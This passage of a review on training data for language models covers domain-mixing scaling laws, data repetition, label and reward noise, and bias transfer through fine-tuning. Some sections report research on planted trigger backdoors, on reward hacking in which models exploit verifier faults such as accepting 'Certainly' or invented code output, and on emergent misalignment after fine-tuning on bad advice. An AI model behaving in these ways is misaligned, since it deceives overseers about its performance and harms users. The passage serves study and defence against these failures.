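The researchers conclude that fine-tuning a large, ready-made model can cost more in the long run than pretraining a small specialised one. They estimate that the small model becomes cheaper overall after it has processed about a trillion tokens in use. But their 3-billion-parameter baseline was pretrained on only 200 billion tokens, while developers of open models now train on many trillions. The experiment therefore did not test the choice a hospital would face between pretraining its own small model and fine-tuning the best open one, which is much stronger than the baseline.

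### The overfitting scaling law

More domain text in pretraining helps at first and then causes overfitting, so the loss curve falls and rises. An ordinary power law cannot describe this shape because it only falls. The company's researchers therefore split the domain's held-out loss into two parts, the training loss and the gap between training and held-out loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}(T,\delta)=\underbrace{A_{\text{train}}T^{\,b_{\text{train}}(\delta)}+C_{\text{train}}(\delta)}_{\text{training loss}}+\underbrace{A_{\text{gap}}(\delta)\,T^{\,b_{\text{gap}}(\delta)}}_{\text{overfitting}}$$

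T is the number of pretraining tokens, and δ is the share that comes from the domain. The exponent b<sub>train</sub> is negative, so training loss keeps falling. The exponent b<sub>gap</sub> is positive but below 1, so overfitting keeps growing, but at a slowing rate. Each exponent is an average of one value for general text and one for domain text, weighted by δ. A larger share of domain text therefore speeds up both learning and overfitting.

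Suppose, using invented numbers, that after T billion tokens the training loss is 1 + 2T<sup>−0.3</sup> and the gap between held-out and training loss is 0.02T<sup>0.6</sup>. After 10 billion tokens, the held-out loss is 2.08, almost all of it training loss. It reaches its minimum of 1.81 at about 77 billion tokens, where the gap grows as fast as the training loss falls. By 200 billion tokens, the held-out loss has risen to 1.89, although the training loss is still falling.

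Fine-tuning lowers the loss further, by an amount that follows another power law in T. The first formula, fitted to music runs with shares of up to 5%, correctly predicted that a 10% run left out of the fit would start to overfit at around 70 billion tokens. But the formula has twelve constants fitted to only a few mixtures, so a developer with a different kind of data would need new pilot runs.

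Three conditions affect which share is best:

- **Distance from the general data.** In an experiment on translating English into Japanese, the researchers reduced Japanese text from 10% to 0.1% of the general data. The benefit of adding translated sentences early rose from about 2% to 5%. If the general data already cover the domain, the model has less to gain.
- **Size of the domain dataset.** A share of 0.1% in a run of 200 billion tokens is 200 million tokens. That is less than one pass over 300 million tokens but about 67 passes over 3 million. With small sets, early mixing eventually did worse than ordinary pretraining. Adding a 30-million-token set only in the last 20 billion tokens worked better than adding it from the start, while a 3-million-token set still caused overfitting.
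- **Length of training.** For music, 10% was the best share in runs of under about 30 billion tokens. In longer runs 5% did better, and past about 240 billion 2% was best. The domain dataset stayed the same size, so a longer run at the same share meant more passes.

Distance between datasets is hard to measure. In the Japanese experiment, every standard similarity measure tracked the benefit. But across music, chemistry and proofs, a classifier trained to distinguish each domain from web text ranked the three in almost exactly the wrong order. It placed music closest to the web, although music gained the most.

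### How many passes a model can tolerate

Other work supports heavy repetition when the repeated text is mixed with fresh general data. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, target loss was lowest after as many as 15 to 20 passes over scarce data such as German and mathematics. The paper exaggerates the difference from models that repeat their whole dataset, for which it gives the usual limit of about four passes. Four passes is roughly where repeated data stop being as good as new data, not where they start doing harm. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a model that repeated everything reached its lowest loss after 16 passes and then got steadily worse.

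Jha and colleagues also found signs that unrepeated web text reduced the harm from repeating scientific papers. They suggest that general text close in meaning to the repeated domain may protect a model best.

*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower best number of passes, at five or six for mathematics, four or five for code, and three or four for Wikipedia and medical text. Its domain datasets made up 2.5 to 10% of all training tokens, compared with 0.15% for the 300-million-token sets, so each extra pass displaced much more web text. This may explain part of the disagreement, but perhaps not all of it, because the best number hardly changed with dataset size within that range. Developers should not treat 33 passes as a target just because a model tolerated that many in one experiment.

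Li and colleagues also found that data from domains with lower loss could be repeated for more passes before doing harm, with a correlation of −0.94. In their simplified theory, the model learns more of the real pattern with each pass but also more of the noise, so repetition becomes harmful after fewer passes when the data are noisier. If that holds for real text, reliability matters more in a small domain dataset than in a web crawl, because the model sees each error several times.

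Larger models overfit sooner when the amount of training stays fixed. Li and colleagues found that when training grows in proportion to the model, as it usually does in practice, larger models can be trained for slightly more passes over the data before they overfit.

### Replay compared with early mixing

Kotha and Liang and the company's researchers agree that training only on general data and then only on domain data wastes some of the domain data. Both groups attribute at least part of the waste to overfitting and find that moving some domain data into pretraining can help more than replay alone. Replay achieved 67% of the possible gain on a logarithmic scale for FineMath, but only 46% for Flan.

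The results conflict for domains that differ greatly from web data. The company's researchers found that early mixing helped most when the general data contained little of the domain. In Kotha and Liang's experiments, code was the domain that differed most from the general data, and moving some of it earlier gave no improvement beyond replay. The experiments differ in model size, length of training and amount of domain data, so either result could depend on scale.

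The company's researchers also compared the two methods on music. Replaying 10% general data helped the ordinary model, but it still did worse than a model with early domain data and no replay. They tried replay shares of only 10% and 20%, whereas Kotha and Liang tested 25% to 87.5% in their mid-training experiments. A larger share might have narrowed the gap.

Most developers have a simpler choice because they cannot repeat the pretraining of their base model. They can still add general data to fine-tuning, try several proportions of it, and measure both the target task and the abilities they want to keep.

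## Which data errors volume cancels and which persist

Replay and early mixing help a model learn more from scarce domain data, but neither corrects mistakes in those data. Newman-Griffis supposes that volume makes up for unreliable data in pretraining. How far it can do so depends on where the errors come from. Random errors are independent of one another and of the example's content, like the occasional slip of a tired annotator. Systematic errors depend on a group, a source or an annotator, as when one clinic always files a disease under the wrong code. Planted errors come from someone who wants to change the model's behaviour. More data cancels random errors, and one can calculate how much more is needed. It does not reduce systematic errors, and it seems to give little protection against planted ones.

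### Random errors in yes-or-no labels

Suppose that a share p of the moles with a certain appearance are malignant, and that annotators flip each label with probability h. A mole then carries the label "malignant" either because it is malignant and the label is right, which has probability p(1 − h), or because it is benign and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − p)h. The share of moles with that label is therefore

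$$q=p(1-h)+(1-p)h=(1-2h)\,p+h$$

If h is 0.2, a true rate of 70% shows up as 62% and a true rate of 30% as 38%. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 24, but the order stays the same. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$q-\tfrac12=(1-2h)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

As long as h is below 0.5, the more common true label is also the more common recorded label, so a model that fits the noisy labels perfectly will still give the right yes-or-no answer. At h = 0.5 the labels contain no information, and above 0.5 more data trains the model to give the wrong answer.

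The cost is in the number of examples. To get back from q to p, one subtracts h and divides by 1 − 2h, and the division magnifies the sampling error too. For equal precision, the number of noisy examples needed for each clean one is

$$\frac{n_{\text{noisy}}}{n_{\text{clean}}}=\frac{q(1-q)}{(1-2h)^2\,p(1-p)}$$

At p = 0.5, the ratio is 1/0.36, or about 2.8, when h = 0.2, and 25 when h = 0.4. It is much higher for rare conditions. If only 1% of moles are malignant and h is 0.2, the ratio is about 46, because among 1,000 moles the annotators correctly label 8 of the 10 malignant ones but also label 198 benign ones as malignant.

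Repetition in a web crawl can often cancel independent errors. If each page mentioning a fact has a 20% chance of getting it wrong, independently of the others, a model that follows the majority has a 20% chance of learning the wrong version from one page, 5.8% from five pages and about 0.04% from 25. Volume therefore protects common facts much better than rare ones. Junk text is a separate problem, and Mohri and colleagues found that large models can tolerate it.

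### Errors concentrated in one group or source

Suppose a disease affects 20% of patients everywhere, and a health system collects 1,000 records, 100 of them from a clinic that misses half its cases. That clinic has 20 ill patients and records 10 of them as ill. Only 10 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, so the dataset is 99% accurate, but the clinic's recorded rate is 10% instead of 20%. With a million records in the same proportions, the clinic contributes 100,000 and records 10,000 of its 20,000 ill patients as ill. The extra data narrows the margin of error for the clinic's rate from about 6 percentage points to 0.2, but the recorded rate is still 10%, so the wrong figure looks more certain.

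If the same 1% of errors had fallen at random across all the records, the recorded rate would have been 20.6% everywhere. The two datasets have the same overall error rate, so that figure cannot be used to tell them apart. A test set from the same health system would not reveal the problem either, because a model that missed half the clinic's cases would match the clinic's labels.

Copying can also turn a random error into a systematic one. If 25 web pages all take a fact from a single source that had a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance of learning the wrong version is still 20%. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traced 1.45 million items from reinforcement learning datasets and found that more than 99.7% came from 20 original sources. A developer who merges several of these datasets may get the same wrong answer several times and mistake the repetition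 for independent agreement.

Using several models to check the data has the same problem. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), cites a finding that nine leading models acting as judges provided the equivalent of only about two independent votes.

### Planted documents in pretraining

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a larger training set dilutes the effect of planted documents. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute jointly pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using more text for larger models. The planted documents were meant to create a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish only when the prompt contained a particular trigger.

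The attack's success depended on the number of planted documents, not their share of the training data. At every model size, 250 documents were enough, while 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

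A likely reason is that clean documents lack the trigger, so they cannot contradict the planted ones. In the flipped-label formula, h is tiny for the whole dataset but close to 1 for inputs with the trigger. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

The same pattern held when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. The number of planted examples again determined the result, while changing the amount of clean data had little effect. In a separate continued-pretraining experiment, training on more clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

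The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, bypassing any filters a developer might use. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. Even so, this is a clear exception to Newman-Griffis's claim about volume. Ordinary tests would probably miss such a backdoor, because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

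### Wrong answers in small fine-tuning sets

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the responses in its data, including the wrong ones. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, with between 10% and 90% of the answers correct. In finance, health and law, performance rose sharply as the correct share went from 10% to 25%, then levelled off. In code, it improved more gradually.

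The paper is inconsistent about the effect of 10 to 25% wrong data, the range that matters most to developers. The results section reports insignificant effects, while the abstract describes a dramatic loss of performance. Each test had only 100 questions, and one model wrote them while another graded the answers. Two of the three authors work for Invisible Technologies, which supplies training data.

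Without any fine-tuning, GPT-4o answered 96 to 100% of the questions acceptably and beat nearly all the fine-tuned versions. When a model has so little left to learn, even a modest number of wrong examples can outweigh the benefit of the right ones.

### How reinforcement learning handles wrong rewards

In reinforcement learning, a verifier takes the place of demonstrations. It is often a program that compares the model's final answer with a reference or runs its code against tests. In the most common method, GRPO, the model writes several responses to the same question. The training algorithm then reinforces the responses whose reward r is above the group's average:

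$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If the verifier flips each reward r with probability h, the expected reward is (1 − 2h)r + h, as with labels. The constant h is the same for every response, so subtracting the average reward removes it. The remaining signal is 1 − 2h times as strong.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extend this to verifiers that make one kind of mistake more often than the other. They define J as the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong responses that it accepts, so a symmetric flip gives J = 1 − 2h. In their simplified model, the share w of wrong responses changes during training at the rate

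$$\dot w=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(w)}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything else in the formula is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. Above zero, wrong responses die out. At zero, nothing changes, and below zero they take over. Rad and colleagues saw the same turning point when they trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python.

They conclude that noise changes how fast a model learns but not the result it eventually reaches. Late in training, w falls in proportion to 1/t² if the verifier never rejects a correct response, but only to 1/t if it sometimes does. Reducing w to a hundredth of its value therefore takes a tenfold increase in t in the first case and a hundredfold increase in the second. With a fixed training budget, a model that learns more slowly ends up worse. The Python models scored 20.8 with clean rewards. At J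 = 0.3, they scored 16.0 when most of the errors were rejections of correct code and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong code.

### The dispute over whether noisy rewards are harmless

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 Python problems and reversed the test results for a random share of the groups. With up to 20% noise, the average score stayed within one point of the clean score of 0.890, though the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 30% noise, the average was two points below the clean score, and from 40% it dropped substantially.

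*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. An earlier study had trained a mathematics model on reference answers that were supposedly all wrong and lost less than 5% on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems. Zhu and Kang checked those answers and found that many were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had not recognised two forms of the same expression as equivalent. After removing 16.4% of the data, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the answers that were really wrong, and it scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than with clean data. It did about as well when the only requirement was to put the answer in a box.

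Smaller amounts of noise did less harm. With 10% wrong answers, the average score on five benchmarks dropped by 1.5 points. Five algorithms that might have been expected to handle noise better than plain GRPO did no better when half the answers were wrong.

The two experiments disagree in large part because Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model returned to a problem, while a wrong reference answer stays wrong on every pass. If a verifier has an independent 20% chance of error on each of five passes, there is a 94% chance that most of its verdicts on a given response will be right. A fixed wrong answer gives five wrong verdicts, so repeating a small dataset does not average out its errors.

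Zhu and Kang also took their wrong answers from the model they were training, so it already tended to make those mistakes. It received 149% more reward on the wrong answers than on the clean ones, and training made it more confident in those mistakes.

Their second test used errors that people had made. They found that 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, needed correction. Models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1% less accurate after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones. This is the most useful result for a developer, because nobody introduced the errors deliberately and 600 examples is a typical size for a small fine-tuning set.

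Some of the strongest evidence that noise is harmless comes from a doubtful benchmark. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Scores for Llama and OLMo models rose only slightly or fell, and the gains largely vanished on a newer competition. Given the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, so it had probably seen the benchmark in pretraining. Researchers still disagree about how much of the gain this explains. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family.

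### Errors that a model learns to exploit

A model in reinforcement learning produces its own training data, so it can find a verifier's mistakes and repeat them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding faults to a perfect verifier for sums of decimal numbers. Random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format had the same effect, because the model learned to avoid that format.

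Accepting wrong answers was more dangerous. In one test, the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with the word and mostly kept doing the arithmetic, but stopped improving at 64.3% accuracy, versus 85.6% with a clean verifier. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% because the model learned to write code and invent the output.

The verifier's initial error rate did not predict which of these would happen. A model that rarely triggers a fault at first can still come to exploit it regularly if doing so earns more reward than solving the problem. Egashira and colleagues found that a verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer stopped the model's progress, while one with a lopsided tolerance made fewer errors but did more damage by causing a collapse.

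Real verifiers have such faults. Gupta and Joshi report that in one run with a language model as judge, 94% of the trained model's outputs were the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as correct. Rule-based checkers tend to make the safer error of rejecting correct responses. In an audit of 226,000 responses that such checkers had rejected, 38.5% were correct.

Not every wrong acceptance leads to this. In one study in the survey, tests for simple Python problems let some wrong solutions pass, which raised the training reward by about eight points without changing accuracy on held-out problems. The model apparently never learned to exploit the errors.

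### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

Errors in a narrow fine-tuning set can also affect behaviour far outside its subject. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues first reported it in early 2025, after they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of several subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. They then asked the fine-tuned models 44 questions designed to draw out harmful behaviour. When asked for quick ways to make money, a version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Versions trained on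 correct answers to the same questions did not behave like this. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones, and they are also harder for developers to spot.

How often these models misbehave varies with the model, the questions and the grader:

- Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of its answers to similar test questions were misaligned.
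- *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates on 168 questions outside the training subject of 26.8% after bad medical advice, 34.5% after bad financial advice and 27.3% after bad advice about sports.
- Wang and colleagues cite a model with 14 billion parameters that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent 99% of the time.

The OpenAI team proposes that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, some of them malicious. When it is then trained on harmful answers, it can easily fit them by becoming more like a malicious character, which also changes its other answers. The team found an internal feature, most active on the speech of morally dubious characters, that could produce misalignment when strengthened and reduce it when weakened. The explanation is also consistent with a result from Betley and colleagues, who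 saw no such effect when the training examples presented the insecure code as teaching material, since the code was just as faulty but writing it no longer implied bad intentions.

The effect can appear when only part of the dataset is wrong. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, or 75% of the code was insecure. The internal feature was already more active with 5% bad data, before the test answers changed. Ouyang and colleagues, who also used GPT-4o, found effects on moral alignment only when more than 75% of the data was wrong, so there is no agreed threshold.

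A few hundred examples can be enough to cause misalignment. Paulo and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on a random 5% of the career advice, or 295 examples, and it became at least as misaligned as with all 5,900. A random 1% had little effect. They also used gradients to estimate each example's influence, much as TracIn does. Training on the most harmful 5% produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, compared with only about 20% for the least harmful 5%. Removing the least influential fifth of the full set raised the rate from 45% to almost 55%, so some bad examples had been diluting the effect of worse ones. The most influential examples differed from model to model.

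These datasets are artificial because someone wrote every bad answer on purpose. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary human-written data, they saw broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. A hospital with a few wrong diagnoses in its records is therefore unlikely to get a malicious model, though it may well get an inaccurate one. The damage can also be easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment that insecure code had caused, and correct health advice worked nearly as well.

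### Reliability per example in fine-tuning

Reliability seems to matter more per example in fine-tuning, mainly because a small set has fewer correct examples to outweigh each wrong one. The formula for random errors is the same at both stages. With evenly split yes-or-no labels and h = 0.2, a set of 1,000 examples is as useful as 360 clean ones. To make up the difference, a developer can either collect about 1,800 more noisy examples or find and correct about 200 wrong labels. Collecting more examples is cheaper for a web crawl, while correcting labels is cheaper for a set of difficult biopsies.

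The behavioural evidence supports the same conclusion but is harder to compare. A few hundred bad answers changed how OLMo 3 responded to many kinds of questions, whereas 250 planted documents in pretraining changed only the response to a trigger. None of these experiments put the same errors into both stages, so nobody knows how large the difference is. The planted documents are also a reason not to dismiss individual examples in pretraining. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers prioritise verifying data used near the end of training, which is sensible as long as they do not ignore where the rest came from.

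The results of an error check also depend on where and when a developer does it. In the health system with a million records, a random check of 200 labels would turn up about two mistakes, making the data look excellent, while the same check at the faulty clinic would turn up about 20. In reinforcement learning, a verifier that looks accurate before training may not stay accurate, so Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring its errors on the model's own responses at both the start and the end of training.

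## Whether fine-tuning data can correct bias from pretraining

Accurate fine-tuning labels do not necessarily remove biases a model learned in pretraining. A model pretrained on text in which nurses are nearly always women may keep that association however carefully a developer checks the fine-tuning data. According to the bias transfer hypothesis, such biases persist through fine-tuning and affect the new task, so developers have to address them before or during pretraining. The rival view is that fine-tuning data overwrite these biases. If that is right, Newman-Griffis's tolerance of flawed pretraining data is easier to defend, because fine-tuning can correct some of the resulting bias.

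The experiments that shaped this dispute date from 2020 to 2024 and used models that are small by current standards. They support both views, under different conditions.

### Features missing from the target data

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain how a bias could survive with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. During fine-tuning, an example with features x and correct label y has the gradient

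$$\nabla\ell=\big(\sigma(w\cdot x)-y\big)\,x$$

where w is the list of weights and σ turns the score into a probability. The gradient is a multiple of x, so a feature that is zero in every fine-tuning example never has its weight changed. Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs has learned to add 4 to the "dog" score whenever a person is in the picture. If no fine-tuning picture contains a person, the weight will still be 4 at the end.

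To test in real networks whether bias from pretraining survives adaptation to new data, Salman and colleagues added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and pretrained ResNet-18 classifiers on the result. They then adapted the classifiers to other datasets that contained no squares. When a square was added to test images, these classifiers made more mistakes than classifiers with clean pretraining. This happened whether the researchers retrained only the last layer or the whole network, though the effect was weaker when they retrained the whole network. Adding the square to more of the pretraining pictures made the original model more sensitive to it but had no clear effect on the adapted one.

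Biases that arise more naturally also survived fine-tuning. A model pretrained on pictures in which dogs, but never cats, appeared with people remained sensitive to people after fine-tuning on pictures without people. ImageNet models associate yellow circles with tennis balls and chain-link patterns with fences. Classifiers adapted from ordinary ImageNet models to CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, still reacted to these shapes overlaid on pictures, while classifiers trained only on CIFAR-10 did not.

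In all these tests, the fine-tuning data lacked the feature. A developer can also include the feature but break its link with the label. When Salman and colleagues put yellow squares on fine-tuning images at random, retraining the whole network removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer did not fully remove it. A face classifier that had learned to associate men with old age kept that association after its last layer was fine-tuned on equal numbers of men and women, balanced by age.

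### Eleven face attributes

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, always retrained the whole network and were more optimistic. They pretrained one ResNet-50 model to tell men from women, so that it would rely heavily on gender, and three control models to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces respectively. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,024 photographs of celebrities to recognise one of 11 other attributes. They measured bias as the false positive rate for women minus the rate for men.

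The gender-trained model ended up more biased than the most biased control for four of the eleven attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes). It was more likely to inherit bias when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data and harder to see than gender. The gender-trained and control models became about equally biased after about 512 fine-tuning images for earrings, but only after about 4,096 for eye bags.

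Models trained from scratch were less biased but much less accurate when images were scarce. Wang and Russakovsky therefore kept a pretrained model and changed the fine-tuning set instead. In their eye-bag test set, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags. The researchers left the test set unchanged and raised that share in the fine-tuning set, either by using different images or by reweighting the ones they had. The table gives results for MoCo, a widely used pretrained image model. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random face with eye bags above a random face without them.

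| Women's share of fine-tuning images with eye bags | AUC, different images | Gap, different images | AUC, reweighted | Gap, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in the test set | **0.88** | −0.46 | **0.89** | −0.45 |
| 30% | **0.88** | −0.27 | **0.89** | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | **−0.05** | 0.86 | **−0.17** |

At 20%, the model's false positive rate was 46 percentage points higher for men than for women. Increasing this to 30% cut the gap by about two fifths without lowering AUC. Reweighting reduced the gap less but needed no new photographs. With only 128 images, larger shifts were necessary.

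This is good evidence that the fine-tuning set can control the final bias, but weaker evidence that it overwrites bias from pretraining. The 20% set was itself heavily skewed, so some of the 46-point gap presumably came from fine-tuning, and the comparison does not separate that effect from the effect of pretraining.

### Objects the pretrained model has rarely seen

Wang and Russakovsky also tested under-representation, where a model pretrained on pump soap, for example, may fail to recognise bar soap. They simulated this with 12 pairs of face attributes, pretraining one model on each attribute in a pair. In fine-tuning, they raised the share of positive examples showing the attribute a model had not been pretrained on from 10% to 30%. This was enough to match a model pretrained on that attribute in 6 of the 12 pairs with 128 images, and in 8 with 1,024.

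A more realistic test used Dollar Street, a collection of photos of household objects in homes around the world at many income levels. The task was to recognise 15 kinds of object after fine-tuning on 128 images, most of them from COCO, a dataset that mainly shows richer places.

| Pretraining data | Fine-tuning images from Dollar Street | Accuracy on Dollar Street |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10% (about 13) | 8.4% |
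| GeoDE, a geographically diverse dataset | 10% (about 13) | 13.1% |
| ImageNet | 20% (about 26) | **21.7%** |

Adding thirteen relevant photographs helped more than pretraining on a different dataset. All three classifiers still performed poorly, given that an answer counted as correct if it was anywhere in the model's top five guesses. A GeoDE model with 26 Dollar Street images might have done better still, but the table doesn't include one.

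### Frozen layers and small updates

Wang and Russakovsky disagree with Salman and colleagues about balanced data, and they attribute the disagreement to Salman and colleagues having frozen most of the network. When only the last layer is trained, each image's embedding stays the same, and fine-tuning can change only the weight given to each number in it. If one of those numbers is higher both for older people and for men, the last layer can't use it to predict age without also being influenced by gender. Retraining the earlier layers can separate age from gender in the embedding.

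The yellow-square results fit this explanation, but freezing is only part of the cause, because bias also survived full fine-tuning when the target data lacked the feature. Wang and Russakovsky also cite earlier work by Kirichenko and colleagues in which retraining just the last layer helped models overcome spurious correlations, in experiments with about 130,000 images of faces. A last layer can ignore gender if the frozen numbers represent it separately and there are enough examples to show that gender doesn't help.

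Many developers now use a method between these extremes. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each original weight matrix W frozen and adds a correction made from two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the correction has rank 8, B and A together have 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in W. Unlike retraining the last layer, LoRA can change representations throughout the network, but only in a limited number of directions.

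Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on hate-speech detection, face classification, translation and other tasks. They found that LoRA was not consistently less fair, and that its rank made little difference. In one face-classification case where LoRA looked worse, the difference disappeared with a stronger pretrained model. But they deliberately avoided fine-tuning tasks that would teach a model to be fair, so their results provide little evidence about whether LoRA can correct a bias. *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* (2024), which is closer to that question, reports that low-rank methods may preserve much of a model's original behaviour even when the fine-tuning data are meant to reduce its toxicity. A developer who wants to correct a bias with LoRA should therefore compare the result with full fine-tuning,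 at least on a smaller model.

### Rebalancing that failed, and bias that fine-tuning added

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested the bias transfer hypothesis on RoBERTa, an early language model, in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They fine-tuned it to infer people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies and to detect toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they altered the model's biases by adding noise to its word representations, applying a debiasing algorithm or removing the pretraining.

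Changing the pretrained model's bias mostly made little difference after fine-tuning. However strongly the debiasing algorithm was applied, the fine-tuned model was still 1.3 times as likely to identify a surgeon correctly when the biography used "he" as when it used "she". In a regression, the fine-tuning data explained most of the variation. When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the model's success on them relative to "he" biographies was 6.5% higher. A large reduction in the pretrained model's bias went with a change of only 0.5%.

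Fine-tuning data seems able to override bias from pretraining, but balancing that data did not remove the bias. When Steed and colleagues balanced the pronouns in biographies within each occupation, the resulting biases had a correlation of 0.94 with the original ones. Deleting every comment that mentioned a group such as gay people removed the old pattern of bias only in a model without pretraining. The pretrained model still classified the word "gay" on its own as toxic, presumably because of how people use it on the web. Deleting the comments leaves a gap in the fine-tuning data, as when a dog classifier is fine-tuned on pictures without people. It is harder to explain why balancing failed. Steed and colleagues point out that equalizing the number of biographies does not change the sentences around the pronouns, so women's biographies may still describe their work differently from men's.

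Other kinds of training can help where balancing the pronouns in fine-tuning data does not. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes adding a stage that explicitly penalizes bias before ordinary fine-tuning. Steed and colleagues cite it as evidence that such a stage can reduce bias in later tasks.

Fine-tuning can also undo fairness achieved in pretraining. In *Bias Mitigation in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Enhanced Fairness and Efficiency*, Zhang and Zhou (2024) trained a small network to predict high incomes from census records. They pretrained it on 60% of the records, with a penalty for treating men and women differently, then fine-tuned only the last layer on the rest, without the penalty. They measured unfairness as the sum of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates. With the strongest penalty, unfairness rose from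 0.008 after pretraining to 0.186 after fine-tuning, even though the earlier layers were frozen. This was close to the 0.223 of a model pretrained without any penalty. The model reduced its prediction error from 18.7% to 17.3% by using the differences that the penalty had discouraged.

### Tests on newer language models

Two studies of chatbots seem to reach opposite conclusions. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) swapped the instruction datasets of two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each model on both. It then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The results grouped more clearly by pretrained model than by instruction dataset, which suggests that the biases came mainly from pretraining. The study mostly used LoRA, which might have favoured this outcome, but results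 from fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral supported it.

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that some biases hardly appear before the later stages of training. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's remark that the answer is C, and counted how often a model abandoned a correct answer for the suggested one. The pretrained Llama 3.1 8B did so 11 times and its instruction-tuned version about 5,950 times. Gemma, Mistral and OLMo showed the same pattern, but Qwen2.5 switched 5,580 times before tuning and about 3,680 after. This may be because its developers had used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, but Gupta and colleagues could not test this. These are raw counts, so a pretrained model that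 initially answered fewer questions correctly also had fewer chances to switch.

Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a latent bias that fine-tuning brings out, which could explain both results. Gupta and colleagues looked for such a bias in the pretrained models' internal activations and, outside the Qwen family, found only a weak trace of it. The two studies also measure different biases, and neither used fine-tuning data designed to correct them. Their results make it unsafe to assume that a bias comes from a single stage of training, but they don't show whether corrective fine-tuning data would work on a current model.

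Ordinary instruction tuning does little to correct gender stereotypes. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more often a model links each of 40 occupations to "he" than to "she", or the reverse. Instruction tuning reduced the average bias from 40.9% to 34.1% in Mistral 7B and from 30.9% to 29.5% in Falcon 40B. The correlation between each model's biases before and after tuning was at least 0.98, so the same occupations stayed linked to "he" or "she".

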